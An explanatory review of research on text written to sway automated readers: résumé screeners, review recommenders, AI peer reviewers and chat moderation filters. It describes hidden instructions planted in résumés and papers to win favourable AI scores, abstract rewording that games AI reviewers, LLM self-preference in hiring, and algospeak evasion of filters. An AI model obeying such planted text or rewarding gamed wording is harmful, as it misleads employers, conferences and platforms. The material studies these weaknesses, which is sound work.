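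When only around 1% of applicants inject text, few of them will compete against another who does, and the gains in the experiment were largest when no rival injected text. However, the experiment tested praise and commands, while real applicants overwhelmingly hide keywords. No one has measured how much a hidden keyword list helps in a working system.

### When the screener's own model writes the résumé

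Far more applicants openly use AI to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that workers on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com wrote 16.8% of cover letters with the site's own AI tool in the months after its launch in April 2023. That figure excludes any letters they wrote with ChatGPT.

A résumé's wording can change a screening decision even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created candidates and wrote several résumés for each, varying the presentation but not the evidence of competence. Llama-3.1-8B, the model best at identifying the stronger candidate, still reversed 29.6% of its pairwise decisions when only the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

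A language model that screens résumés may show *self-preference*, a tendency to score text it wrote itself above comparable text by others. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They deleted the summary at the top of each résumé and had nine language models write a new one from the rest. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

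The larger models strongly favoured their own summaries over human ones. After adjusting for measurable features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, Xu and colleagues estimated the bias at 67% to 82%. These figures are gaps between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In a smaller test with 18 human raters, three models tended to choose their own summaries even when the raters thought the human version was better.

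A model that picks its own text over a person's may be favouring polished AI prose, whichever model wrote it, rather than its own style. When both summaries came from language models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Either way, applicants who write their own summaries are at a disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five human-written résumés and five matching versions written by the screening model, with four interviews available. Applicants who used that model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

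Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%. Replacing the small models with two coin flips would have produced most of that drop, cutting the bias to 41%, because the coins would overrule GPT-4o whenever both came up against it. The lower bias doesn't prove that the panel chooses better candidates.

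A more realistic test gives the screener the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV, the letter or both, producing 414,000 evaluations.

When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, 0.45 points above their average for the same candidate. They scored letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, candidates whose CVs matched the job well scored 2.25 points higher on the CV alone than those with a moderate match. Evaluators still modestly favoured their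 own letters when they saw the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

Small differences in score still matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues took the 25 candidates that each evaluator ranked highest on their CVs and counted how many dropped out of the top 25 once letters were added. In the worst pairing, all 25 used Llama-3.1-8B and their weaker rivals all used DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced 1.8 of the 25 qualified candidates on average, and as many as 3.2 with some evaluators and pairings, in addition to the roughly two who drop out even when everyone uses the same model. In a real pool, strong and weak candidates would use a mix of tools, so the typical loss should be smaller. The researchers assigned candidates to jobs themselves, and no human recruiter checked which ones were qualified.

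The audit also helps explain the preferences. Of the 19 features measured in the letters, similarity to the job advertisement raised scores the most, nearly three times as much as the next feature, readability. After accounting for these features, which model wrote a letter had almost no further effect on its score. Applicants who hide a copy of the job requirements in their résumés are therefore trying to increase a similarity that screeners do reward, and an AI tool can increase it legitimately in a few seconds.

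### The information in a cover letter

Employers used to have a good reason to value a letter that closely fitted the job. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Tailoring a letter takes time and attention. If abler or more committed applicants find this easier or more worthwhile, an employer can learn something from the letter even if the job doesn't involve tailoring letters.

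In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined whether this still holds, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it addressed the particular job, and used click records to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation above average in tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Applicants who spent longer on their letters tailored them more and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 the advantage of a tailored letter had fallen to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Letters from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, against 5.2 for letters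 written before ChatGPT, and the AI-written letters that took more time scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent on a letter.

The five-star result covers only people who got the job, so it could partly reflect whom employers chose. But the change is large compared with its margin of error.

To estimate what employers lose, Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the market before ChatGPT. They assumed that abler workers find effort easier, and inferred each worker's ability and costs from their bid and the time they spent. They also estimated how much employers would pay for ability. They then removed the letters from the model and recalculated the bids and who would win. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason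 is that abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when price mattered more.

Those hires come from a simulated market in which letters contain no information, and "ability" is an estimate that depends on the model's assumptions. The simulation also predicts that wages fall by 5% and that employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs. Cui and colleagues studied the real launch of the AI tool on the same site and found no change in wages or overall hiring over about five months. That doesn't refute the simulation, because employers can hire the same number of people at the same wages and still choose worse ones, but the damage to the quality of hires remains a prediction.

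Cui and colleagues observed employers changing what they looked at. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced employers. The correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and getting a reply rose by 22%. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, which would make letters less useful for telling people apart.

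Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested the loss of information in an experiment. In 2023 they recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them, about half for jobs and half for start-up funding. In the hiring half, each writer had worked in either data science or management consulting but applied for a job in each, first without ChatGPT and then with it, so the researchers knew which applications came from people with experience in the field. Judges who had hired in that field knew which pitches involved ChatGPT and estimated the chance that each writer had worked in it.

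On average, access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The pitches became more alike, and the judges found it harder to tell which writers were experts. They did not become more gullible, since they put the average chance of real expertise at 45% with or without ChatGPT, close to the true 50%. They were also willing to pay about $2 more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation.

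These judges were poor at the task even when the pitches were written without ChatGPT. Their average squared error on those pitches was about 0.30, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. ChatGPT barely changed that average, but its effects were clearer in other measures. For example, the judges made 617 confident and correct guesses about ChatGPT pitches, compared with 703 about slightly fewer unaided ones. The experiment is good evidence that AI writing removes some information, though the judges got little from the unaided pitches.

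AI writing can also add information. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. The effect depends mostly on whether the boost goes to experts or to everyone else. If it mainly helps non-experts, the two groups start to look the same, as happened among writers from English-speaking countries. Among writers from other countries, ChatGPT helped experts more, perhaps because they knew their field's English vocabulary and could direct the tool better, and the judges' errors about this group fell. These experts resemble the applicant who already knew SQL and only needed to say so in the right words.

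### Training a new screener on these files

None of these studies compared a model trained on adapted applications with one trained on unadapted ones, so we can only infer what a vendor's new screener would learn from these applications and the decisions that followed.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a choice Galdin and Silbert made about their method. They decided against training a model on which applications succeeded before ChatGPT and using it to score later letters, because the features that predicted success depended on how people wrote at the time. Their results suggest how badly such a screener might go wrong. Among applicants hired before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job. Letters from the AI tool score almost 7 points above the old average for tailoring. A simple model fitted to the old records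 would therefore predict that these applicants have about a 12 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job, but in the newer records tailoring doesn't predict that outcome. This estimate is rough because it applies a pattern found among people who were hired to everyone who applied.

Newer records would correct this only if their labels came from a source that had detected the change. Whether they do therefore depends largely on who made the earlier decisions, which the later section on retraining covers in full.

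Suppose first that a vendor uses an old AI screener's shortlists as training labels. Imagine that 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 400 places on the shortlist, and 500 of the applicants used the screener's own model to write their résumés. If that made them 40% more likely to be shortlisted, which is near the middle of the range in Xu and colleagues' simulation, about 233 of them would get through, compared with 167 of the others. In the new training data, résumés in the model's style would have a 47% success rate and the rest 33%. The new screener would learn that the style predicts success, which would be true for these labels. It would learn the same about closeness to the job advertisement. Pagan and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in success rates would be much smaller if the old screener also saw full CVs.

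Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could "lock in" the style of the dominant model, though they did not test this. The injection experiment suggests that once nearly everyone writes in the same style, it can't make any applicant stand out. It can still count against the few who don't use it, and a screener retrained at that point would have few examples of their writing, many of them labelled as failures. This would hurt people who write their own applications and people who use a small free model because they can't pay for a better one.

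If the labels instead come from employers like those on Freelancer.com, the new screener would probably learn to give less weight to the letter and more to work history and reputation. These are harder to fake, so the screener might well be more accurate than one that trusted letters. But it would be worse for capable newcomers, who had few ways to stand out besides a good letter. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

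A screener that a vendor trained on many years of pooled records would still overrate today's tailored letters, but by less than one trained only on old data.

Screeners that learn to discount polished prose could underrate some applicants. Cowgill and colleagues found that help from ChatGPT made expertise easier to see in writers from non-English-speaking countries. If most of the training data came from applicants whose expertise became harder to see with ChatGPT's help, the screener would learn that pattern and might mark down experts from those countries for text that should have helped them. The same problem could arise for any group whose use of AI differs from the average.

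Hidden keywords would mainly distort what a model learns about rare skills. At about 1% of résumés, they would hardly affect what it learns about a common one. But if, among 100,000 résumés, 200 honestly listed a rare certificate and 100 others named it in hidden text when the applicant didn't hold it, a third of the résumés naming the certificate would be false. If those 100 applicants did badly at interview, the screener would learn to undervalue the certificate, which would hurt the people who really hold it. Some applicants who hide skills in their résumés may really have them, but the hireEZ study can't show how many.

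The vendor may also no longer be able to find the problem. Once software extracts the text from a PDF, hidden words look the same as visible ones. Zhang and colleagues' detectors work by comparing the text with how the page looks, so a firm that stores only extracted skills could not run them on its old records. It would need to keep the original files or record a warning about hidden text when each résumé arrives.

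Old résumés can shape a new screener even without retraining. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a system that picks a few representative résumés from a company's own collection and puts them in a language model's prompt as examples. A manipulated résumé would have little effect in a large training set, but as one of a few examples it could influence every decision the system makes. Choosing representative résumés should make an unusual one less likely to be picked. It would also favour whatever style most applicants use, so as more applicants adopted AI-written prose, the examples would too.

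## What happens when sellers and authors write for automated readers of reviews and papers?

Unlike an applicant, who writes about herself, a shop or hotel is ranked on text that its customers are supposed to write. A seller who wants better reviews has to write them in a customer's name or pay someone else to. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 UK government study that found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. A seller can now produce such reviews in seconds with a language model.

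### Can anyone spot a generated review?

Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the casual style of real customers. They asked 288 adults in the UK to judge whether each of the 50 reviews was real or AI-written. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

They judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones to be real, so their answers had almost nothing to do with who wrote the text. The more stars a review gave, the more often they called it fake, whether or not it was.

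Seven leading language models from early 2025 did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. Most labeled nearly every review real, and on average they detected only 9% of the generated ones. Grok-3 labeled all 50 reviews real and so scored 50%.

Fifty reviews is a small sample, and newer models may do better. A platform can also check things that a reader can't, such as whether the account bought the product. But if a review site retrains its filter on the verdicts of moderators who judge by the text alone, and those moderators resemble these participants, their labels would depend on a review's rating and have almost no relation to who wrote it. The filter would learn to flag positive reviews more often, which would hurt honest sellers with happy customers and help anyone posting fake complaints about a rival.

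### Training a recommender on generated reviews

Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) tested the fourth step of the loop directly in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*. They trained the same hotel recommender on human reviews and on AI-written ones, then compared how well the two versions worked.

The data came from TripAdvisor and ended in 2012, so people wrote every review. Filtering left 56,593 reviews by 6,920 guests of 1,969 hotels. GPT-4o-mini wrote two substitutes for each review. The *polished* version started from the guest's own text and ratings, as if the guest had asked a chatbot to improve a draft. The *generated* version used only the ratings and facts about the hotel and the stay, as if the platform had written the review itself.

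The recommender predicts how many stars a guest will give a hotel. It learns a list of numbers for each guest and each hotel, and also uses the latest reviews the guest wrote and the hotel received. Ziv and colleagues held back each guest's most recent rating and had the system predict it. The rating error in the table is the root-mean-square error in stars, so lower is better.

For the ranking score, they took guests whose held-back rating was five stars and had the system rank the hotel each guest had rated among 99 others that the guest had not reviewed. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, tenth place 1/10 and anything lower 0. The table gives the average score.

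| Reviews used in training | Reviews read in the test | Rating error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.154 | 0.061 |
| Human | Human | 1.014 | 0.078 |
| Polished | Polished | 1.029 | 0.067 |
| Generated | Generated | 1.052 | 0.063 |
| Human | Generated | 1.011 | 0.077 |
| Generated | Human | 1.041 | 0.062 |

Using any text cut the error in predicted ratings by 9% to 12% compared with using none. Human text was the best to train on, whichever kind the system read afterwards. When both systems read human reviews, the one trained on human reviews had a 2.6% lower rating error and a 26% higher ranking score than the one trained on generated reviews. When both read generated reviews, the differences were 3.9% and 22%. The system trained on human reviews also recommended hotels of a slightly higher class, averaging 3.81 official stars against about 3.77.

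The system trained on human reviews predicted just as well when it read generated ones, so those reviews must still have contained the information it needed. The harm came from training on generated reviews, which were much more alike than human ones. The whole generated collection had about 18,000 different words, compared with 193,000 in the human reviews. Tone also affected the results. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same ratings and hotel facts but told to sound enthusiastic, training on its reviews gave an error of 1.030, which closed more than half the gap with human text. Ziv and colleagues suggest that a stronger tone gives the system clearer signals of what a guest thought.

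Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare errors across guests, but they don't measure how much retraining the same system from a different random start would change the results. The experiment also covers only one type of recommender, and the cross-tests in the last two rows used generated reviews but not polished ones.

These results differ from those in the previous section, where old records were a poor guide to new cover letters, because the AI-written hotel reviews preserved the link between words and outcomes. GPT-4o-mini wrote each review to fit a guest's real rating, so warm words still meant a satisfied guest. On Freelancer.com, AI text broke that link, and a tailored letter stopped being a sign of a careful worker.

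A seller's fake reviews are more like the cover letters. Each has a false rating, and the system learns to predict ratings, so a fake could do more harm than an honest review in AI prose. But Ziv and colleagues replaced every review, while sellers would add theirs to a much larger number of real ones. The experiment didn't test such mixtures, and its AI text came from researchers with no incentive to promote a hotel, so it provides little evidence of how much damage sellers do now.

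Ziv and colleagues advise platforms to base training on human-written reviews. This is hard because, in the guessing experiment, neither people nor general-purpose models could identify those reviews by reading them.

### Authors and AI reviewers

Scientific conferences and journals choose what to publish through peer review, in which other researchers criticise and often score each submission. Authors now have good reason to expect that a language model will read their submissions too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers a review labelled as AI-generated, without a score or recommendation. Many reviewers also use chatbots on their own initiative. The survey cites an estimate by Russo Latona and colleagues that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning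 conference, involved AI help. Papers that received such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers that did not.

Models differ widely in how strictly they score papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers and found that many overrated the weaker submissions. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below it.

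Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. According to the survey, an audit by Lin in July 2025 found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with concealed text asking for a favourable review. The audit doesn't show how common the practice is. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also reports that, in tests, simple hidden instructions raised the ratings of many low-scoring papers high enough for acceptance, though some model families were much less susceptible than others.

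### Rewording the abstract

Authors can also sway an AI reviewer with visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 100 papers. ICLR had rejected 40 of them in 2025, and Agents4Science, a conference that accepts AI-generated research, had rejected another 40. The journal *Nature Communications* had published the other 20.

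A program wrote new versions of a paper's abstract, had an AI reviewer score the paper with each one, and kept the best for the next round. The researchers tried three variants. The first had to preserve the abstract's exact meaning, the second wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third made the claims sound stronger.

The best of the three variants raised the average score of more than 60% of the 80 rejected papers. The rise was statistically significant for about 38% of the 80, based on eight AI reviews before the change and eight after. Three attempts with a 5% false-alarm rate could produce a significant rise by chance for up to 15% of papers, so chance alone would not produce 38%.

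The successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of ten when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. These averages exclude the unsuccessful papers. If those papers' scores had not changed, the average gain across all 80 papers would have been about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT.

Attempts to raise the AI's score succeeded more than 50% of the time for papers it had clearly rejected, compared with less than 30% for borderline papers. Part of this difference may be because some of the rejected papers happened to draw harsh reviews the first time and would have scored higher on a second reading anyway.

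The same model rewrote and reviewed each paper in the main test, so its preference for its own writing may explain some of the gain. But abstracts tuned for one model also raised scores from other models, though less often, so an author could benefit without knowing which model a conference uses.

The method worked less well on the *Nature Communications* papers, where the abstract was a smaller share of a longer text. With Gemini as the reviewer, it succeeded for four of the 20 papers. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it succeeded for one, the number expected by chance.

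### Revising in response to AI reviews

Most authors would ask a chatbot for a review, revise the paper and perhaps repeat, rather than run a search like that. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) simulated this with 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language technology. The open model Qwen3.6-35B both reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds. Each round revised the latest version in response to its review, even if an earlier version had scored higher.

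When the editor could make only cosmetic changes, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But AI reviewers often give the same paper different scores. When Hatzel and colleagues had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly, 27% ended higher and 28% lower, so the cosmetic edits had a real but small effect. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, of which 42% went up and 19% went down.

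In another setting, the editor was encouraged to do whatever would get the paper accepted, including inventing results. This worked less well than the cosmetic edits, and the gain across all papers did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The model mostly added material about methods and rarely fabricated evidence. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that its safety training held it back, or that its additions contradicted the rest of the paper and were penalised in the next review.

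The gains in the abstract experiment were much larger, probably because Li and colleagues' program tried many versions and kept those that scored well. It could therefore find wording that suited the reviewer even when no criticism had suggested it.

### Does revising for an AI reviewer make a paper better?

There is a good case that AI feedback helps authors. Wang and colleagues' survey cites a study in which 57.4% of 308 researchers rated GPT-4's feedback on their manuscripts as helpful or very helpful. In a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints, AI feedback made authors 12.55% more likely to revise within a month, and the effect was larger for authors with fewer colleagues to ask. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a measure that combined correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%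 and the best human review of each paper scored 48.2%, although the model's individual criticisms were less often correct.

A paper can improve without any change to its science. The survey describes a system called APRES, which revises a paper's presentation while keeping its scientific content fixed. Experts often preferred the revised versions. So a score that rises without new evidence doesn't prove that the author has gamed the reviewer, because the paper may have become easier to follow.

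This explanation doesn't fully account for how the scores rose. AI reviewers rate a paper's soundness (whether its methods are valid and its evidence supports its claims) separately from its presentation (how well it is written). In Li and colleagues' experiment, new abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. A clearer abstract might help a reviewer understand a method it had misread, but the rest of the paper already contained the methods and results. Li and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that human reviewers would judge both versions equally.

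Yang and colleagues, also cited in the survey, went further and changed the presentation of whole papers but not the evidence. Their method succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Criticisms sometimes became milder or disappeared even though the weaknesses remained.

A similar result from Baumann and colleagues is more doubtful. They reported that rewriting papers without changing their science raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the instructions in that experiment didn't strictly forbid changes of substance. When they used a version without the riskiest instructions, scores rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%, which was not significant by their standard.

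Dycke and Gurevych ran the reverse test, changing the science and leaving the style alone. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke a step in the reasoning that a conclusion depended on, and others changed only the surface. The survey reports that the AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. An author might therefore raise the model's score by rewording the abstract but not by repairing such a flaw.

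AI feedback can help authors who use it to find and fix specific problems, but a higher score from an AI reviewer is poor evidence that they have fixed any. Human reviewers would have to score the original and revised versions of many papers to show how often a higher AI score accompanies a real improvement, and Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study.

### What conferences allow

Hidden instructions are easy to distinguish from legitimate editing, and conferences have drawn the line between editing and cheating there. The table gives the 2026 rules at four large AI conferences, based on summaries by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

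| Conference | May reviewers use AI? | Hidden instructions in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Yes, if they disclose it and take responsibility | Collusion; authors and reviewers may both be accountable |
| ICML | Depends on which of two policies they are under | Rejection, which can extend to the author's other papers |
| CVPR | Not to write reviews | Ethics violation, with possible rejection before review |
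| AISTATS | No | Misconduct |

ICML also hid text in manuscripts. The organisers inserted random markers that would leave a trace in a review if someone had given the paper to a chatbot. They checked the suspicious reviews by hand and penalised reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to.

These bans don't cover an author who rewords an abstract until a chatbot rates it highly, and a rule against this would be hard to enforce because the result looks like ordinary editing. ICML offers authors AI feedback before the deadline. The feedback is meant to improve papers, but it also gives authors practice in writing for an AI reader.

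### Papers and reviews as training data

Researchers train reviewer models on past submissions. OpenReviewer, for example, was trained on about 79,000 reviews, according to Wang and colleagues' survey. SPARK, which was trained on 600,000 reviews from the public platform OpenReview, filters research ideas before anyone turns them into papers. Papers also reach models indirectly through pretraining data, which for the language model OLMo included 38.8 million academic documents.

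At least some of these collections are recent enough to contain adapted text. One dataset in the survey covers 18,936 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, a period that includes the first hidden instructions and several years of AI-assisted reviewing. But the survey found no case in which anyone had traced a particular paper or review into a training set, shown that it changed the resulting model, and linked that change to a later decision.

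Earlier acceptance decisions also affect which papers are available for training. Hatzel and colleagues note that many datasets contain mostly accepted papers. In their own data, about a third of the papers were rejected, and these averaged 1.1 reviews each, compared with 2.0 for accepted papers. If AI reviews helped some papers get accepted, those papers are more likely to be in the next training set.

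As with hiring records, what a new reviewer model learns depends largely on who supplied the labels. If rewording an abstract swayed a chatbot reviewer, a model trained on that chatbot's review would learn to reward the rewording. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, a maker of AI-text detection software, that classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. If that is right, a model trained on all of those reviews would get about a fifth of its labels from other models.

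## How do users adapt to content moderation, and does retraining keep up?

The feedback loop can run much faster in content moderation than in hiring, because someone whose chat message is blocked knows within seconds and can try again, while a job applicant may wait weeks for a decision and never learn the reason. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, text filters process an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. When the filters block messages, users change their wording. Moderators, user reports and appeals then provide labels for some of the new messages, and Roblox adds these to the training data for its next filters (Roblox, 2025).

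To learn to catch evasive messages, a moderation model needs to be retrained on examples that someone has labelled as violations. A hiring model retrained on rewritten résumés, by contrast, may end up rewarding the rewriting. To find evasive messages for training the classifier that stops users from sharing personal details, Roblox (2025) says it samples conversations in which the filter did not block a user it had blocked before, because these are more likely to contain wording that got past it.

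When nobody notices an evasion, the message stays up. If the platform then labels every message it left up as harmless, the next model learns that the disguise is harmless too.

### What users do after a block

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and their co-authors (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four Roblox games in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had replaced some or all of the text in 88,273 of the messages, about 4%, with hash marks.

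To see how people respond to masking, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. Many of these users reworded the message and tried again, and some tested variants until one got through. The mask helped them by showing which part of a message had triggered the filter. The filter seemed to evaluate most messages in isolation, so it often missed meaning that emerged only over a conversation.

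This is good evidence for the second step of the loop, but it doesn't show how common evasion is. The sample included only users with at least seven masked messages, so it left out anyone who dropped the subject after having one message masked. A small group of users also accounted for most of the masking.

Some users do seem to comply with moderation. In Roblox's experiments, warnings and time-outs reduced filtered chat messages by 5% and penalties following abuse reports by 6%. Better evasion could also explain the drop in filtered messages, since a message that gets past the filter isn't counted. Evasion is less likely to explain the drop in penalties, because reports come from people who have read the message. Roblox (2026) has since begun using AI to rephrase profanity automatically. Everyone in the chat sees the acceptable version, which may teach users the rules, and the sender also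 sees what was unacceptable.

### Wording meant for people and not for machines

*Algospeak* is wording that people alter so that readers still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to detect it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes a trade-off in which the more a writer alters a message, the less likely a filter is to catch it, but the fewer readers can follow it.

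If U is the share of readers who understand a message and D is the chance that the filter detects it, an evader wants to make U × (1 − D) as large as possible. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Version of the message | Readers who understand it | Chance of detection | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Moderately altered | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| Heavily altered | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

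The evader picks the moderate version. Suppose retraining then raises that version's chance of detection from 40% to 90%. Its reach falls to 7%, so the evader switches to the heavily altered version. The filter now catches only 5% of the evader's messages, but retraining has still worked, because the evader has lost more than three quarters of the audience. The gain lasts until readers learn the new code.

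Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They altered each sentence in seven ways, each to five degrees, which gave 700 versions. They then tested whether seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, recover the original words. As the degree of alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and recovery fell significantly in 33.

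For the type of algospeak that evaded detection fastest, it took between 1.7 and 3.7 altered words, depending on the model, to get most sentences past detection, according to curves fitted to the results. Oddly, the same models could no longer recover the original words in most sentences after only 0.5 to 1.2 alterations. If human readers were like these models, this type of algospeak would be useless, because readers would stop understanding it before it got past the filter.

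People who share slang and know the context can probably follow much more. The recovery test was also strict, because the model had to reconstruct the original wording almost exactly, whereas a reader needs only the gist. The study is therefore better evidence that a trade-off exists than of where human readers stop understanding.

### How fast do classifiers go out of date?

*HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical dictionary of hateful terms, notes that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in accuracy when hate-speech classifiers were applied to text from long before or after their training data. Such drops may occur because users are evading the filter or because they are talking about something new.

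*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It scored them using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. Most of the other models also did worse at identifying later hateful posts and better at identifying later harmless ones.

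That pattern may come more from the sample than from the models, because F1 for hateful posts also falls when such posts become rarer. One small model in the test caught no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the 2017 sample and 29% of the 2022 sample. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, so it covered the period these posts came from.

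Other evidence suggests that new subjects are a large part of the problem. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) attributes most of the accuracy loss in its datasets to changes of topic. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested commercial moderation tools on six topics that had recently begun to attract hate, including vaccines, masks and the Capitol riot, and found that several missed much of that hate. A classifier can miss a new insult about masks even if nobody is trying to hide it.

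Deliberately disguising comments also lowers detectors' accuracy. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered the comments in a standard toxicity dataset in nine ways. Nine existing detectors, two of them commercial, were 14% to 36% less accurate on the altered comments than on the originals. These figures measure how vulnerable the detectors are to disguise, but not how much accuracy they lose on a real platform, where most comments aren't disguised. The researchers also say that the disguises in a collection of real users' comments are milder than theirs.

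### How much does retraining restore?

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) updated a small classifier with 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the old model was likely to get them wrong or was unsure about them. They tested the updated classifier on later comments from the same source and on DynaHate, a separate dataset of hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from their published accuracy figures.

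| Test data | Toxic comments caught, before and after the update | Harmless comments wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments, same source | 84.5% → 87.8% | 22% → 21% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% → 85.2% | 63% → 71% |

The old model performed only slightly worse on the later comments, and the update improved it slightly without causing more false alarms. The gain on DynaHate looks much larger, but the updated model also flagged more harmless comments. Part of the gain may come from a new threshold for calling a comment toxic. Xin and colleagues set both models' thresholds to catch 85% of toxic comments where possible, but they used old data for the old model and new data for the updated one. They could have tested this by resetting the old model's threshold on the new data without retraining it.

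Retraining only on the latest disguises can also make a model worse at detecting earlier ones, which gives users a reason to go back to them. Kang and colleagues trained a detector on their nine types of disguise one after another. The final detector averaged 78.3% accuracy across all nine when each round used only the newest type, and 85.9% when each round also used all the earlier data. Their own method reached 86.5% by keeping a few old examples and using a language model to generate possible meanings for the disguised text.

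In November 2025, the first version of Roblox's personal-details classifier had an F1 score of 94% on the company's own chat data. On a refreshed test set, that version scored 63% and its successor 91%, according to Roblox's notes on the new model. But besides the change of test, the successor also reads the surrounding conversation and covers 189 languages instead of 17. The figures therefore don't show how much of the old model's lower score came from users adapting, or how much of the new model's lead came from fresher data.

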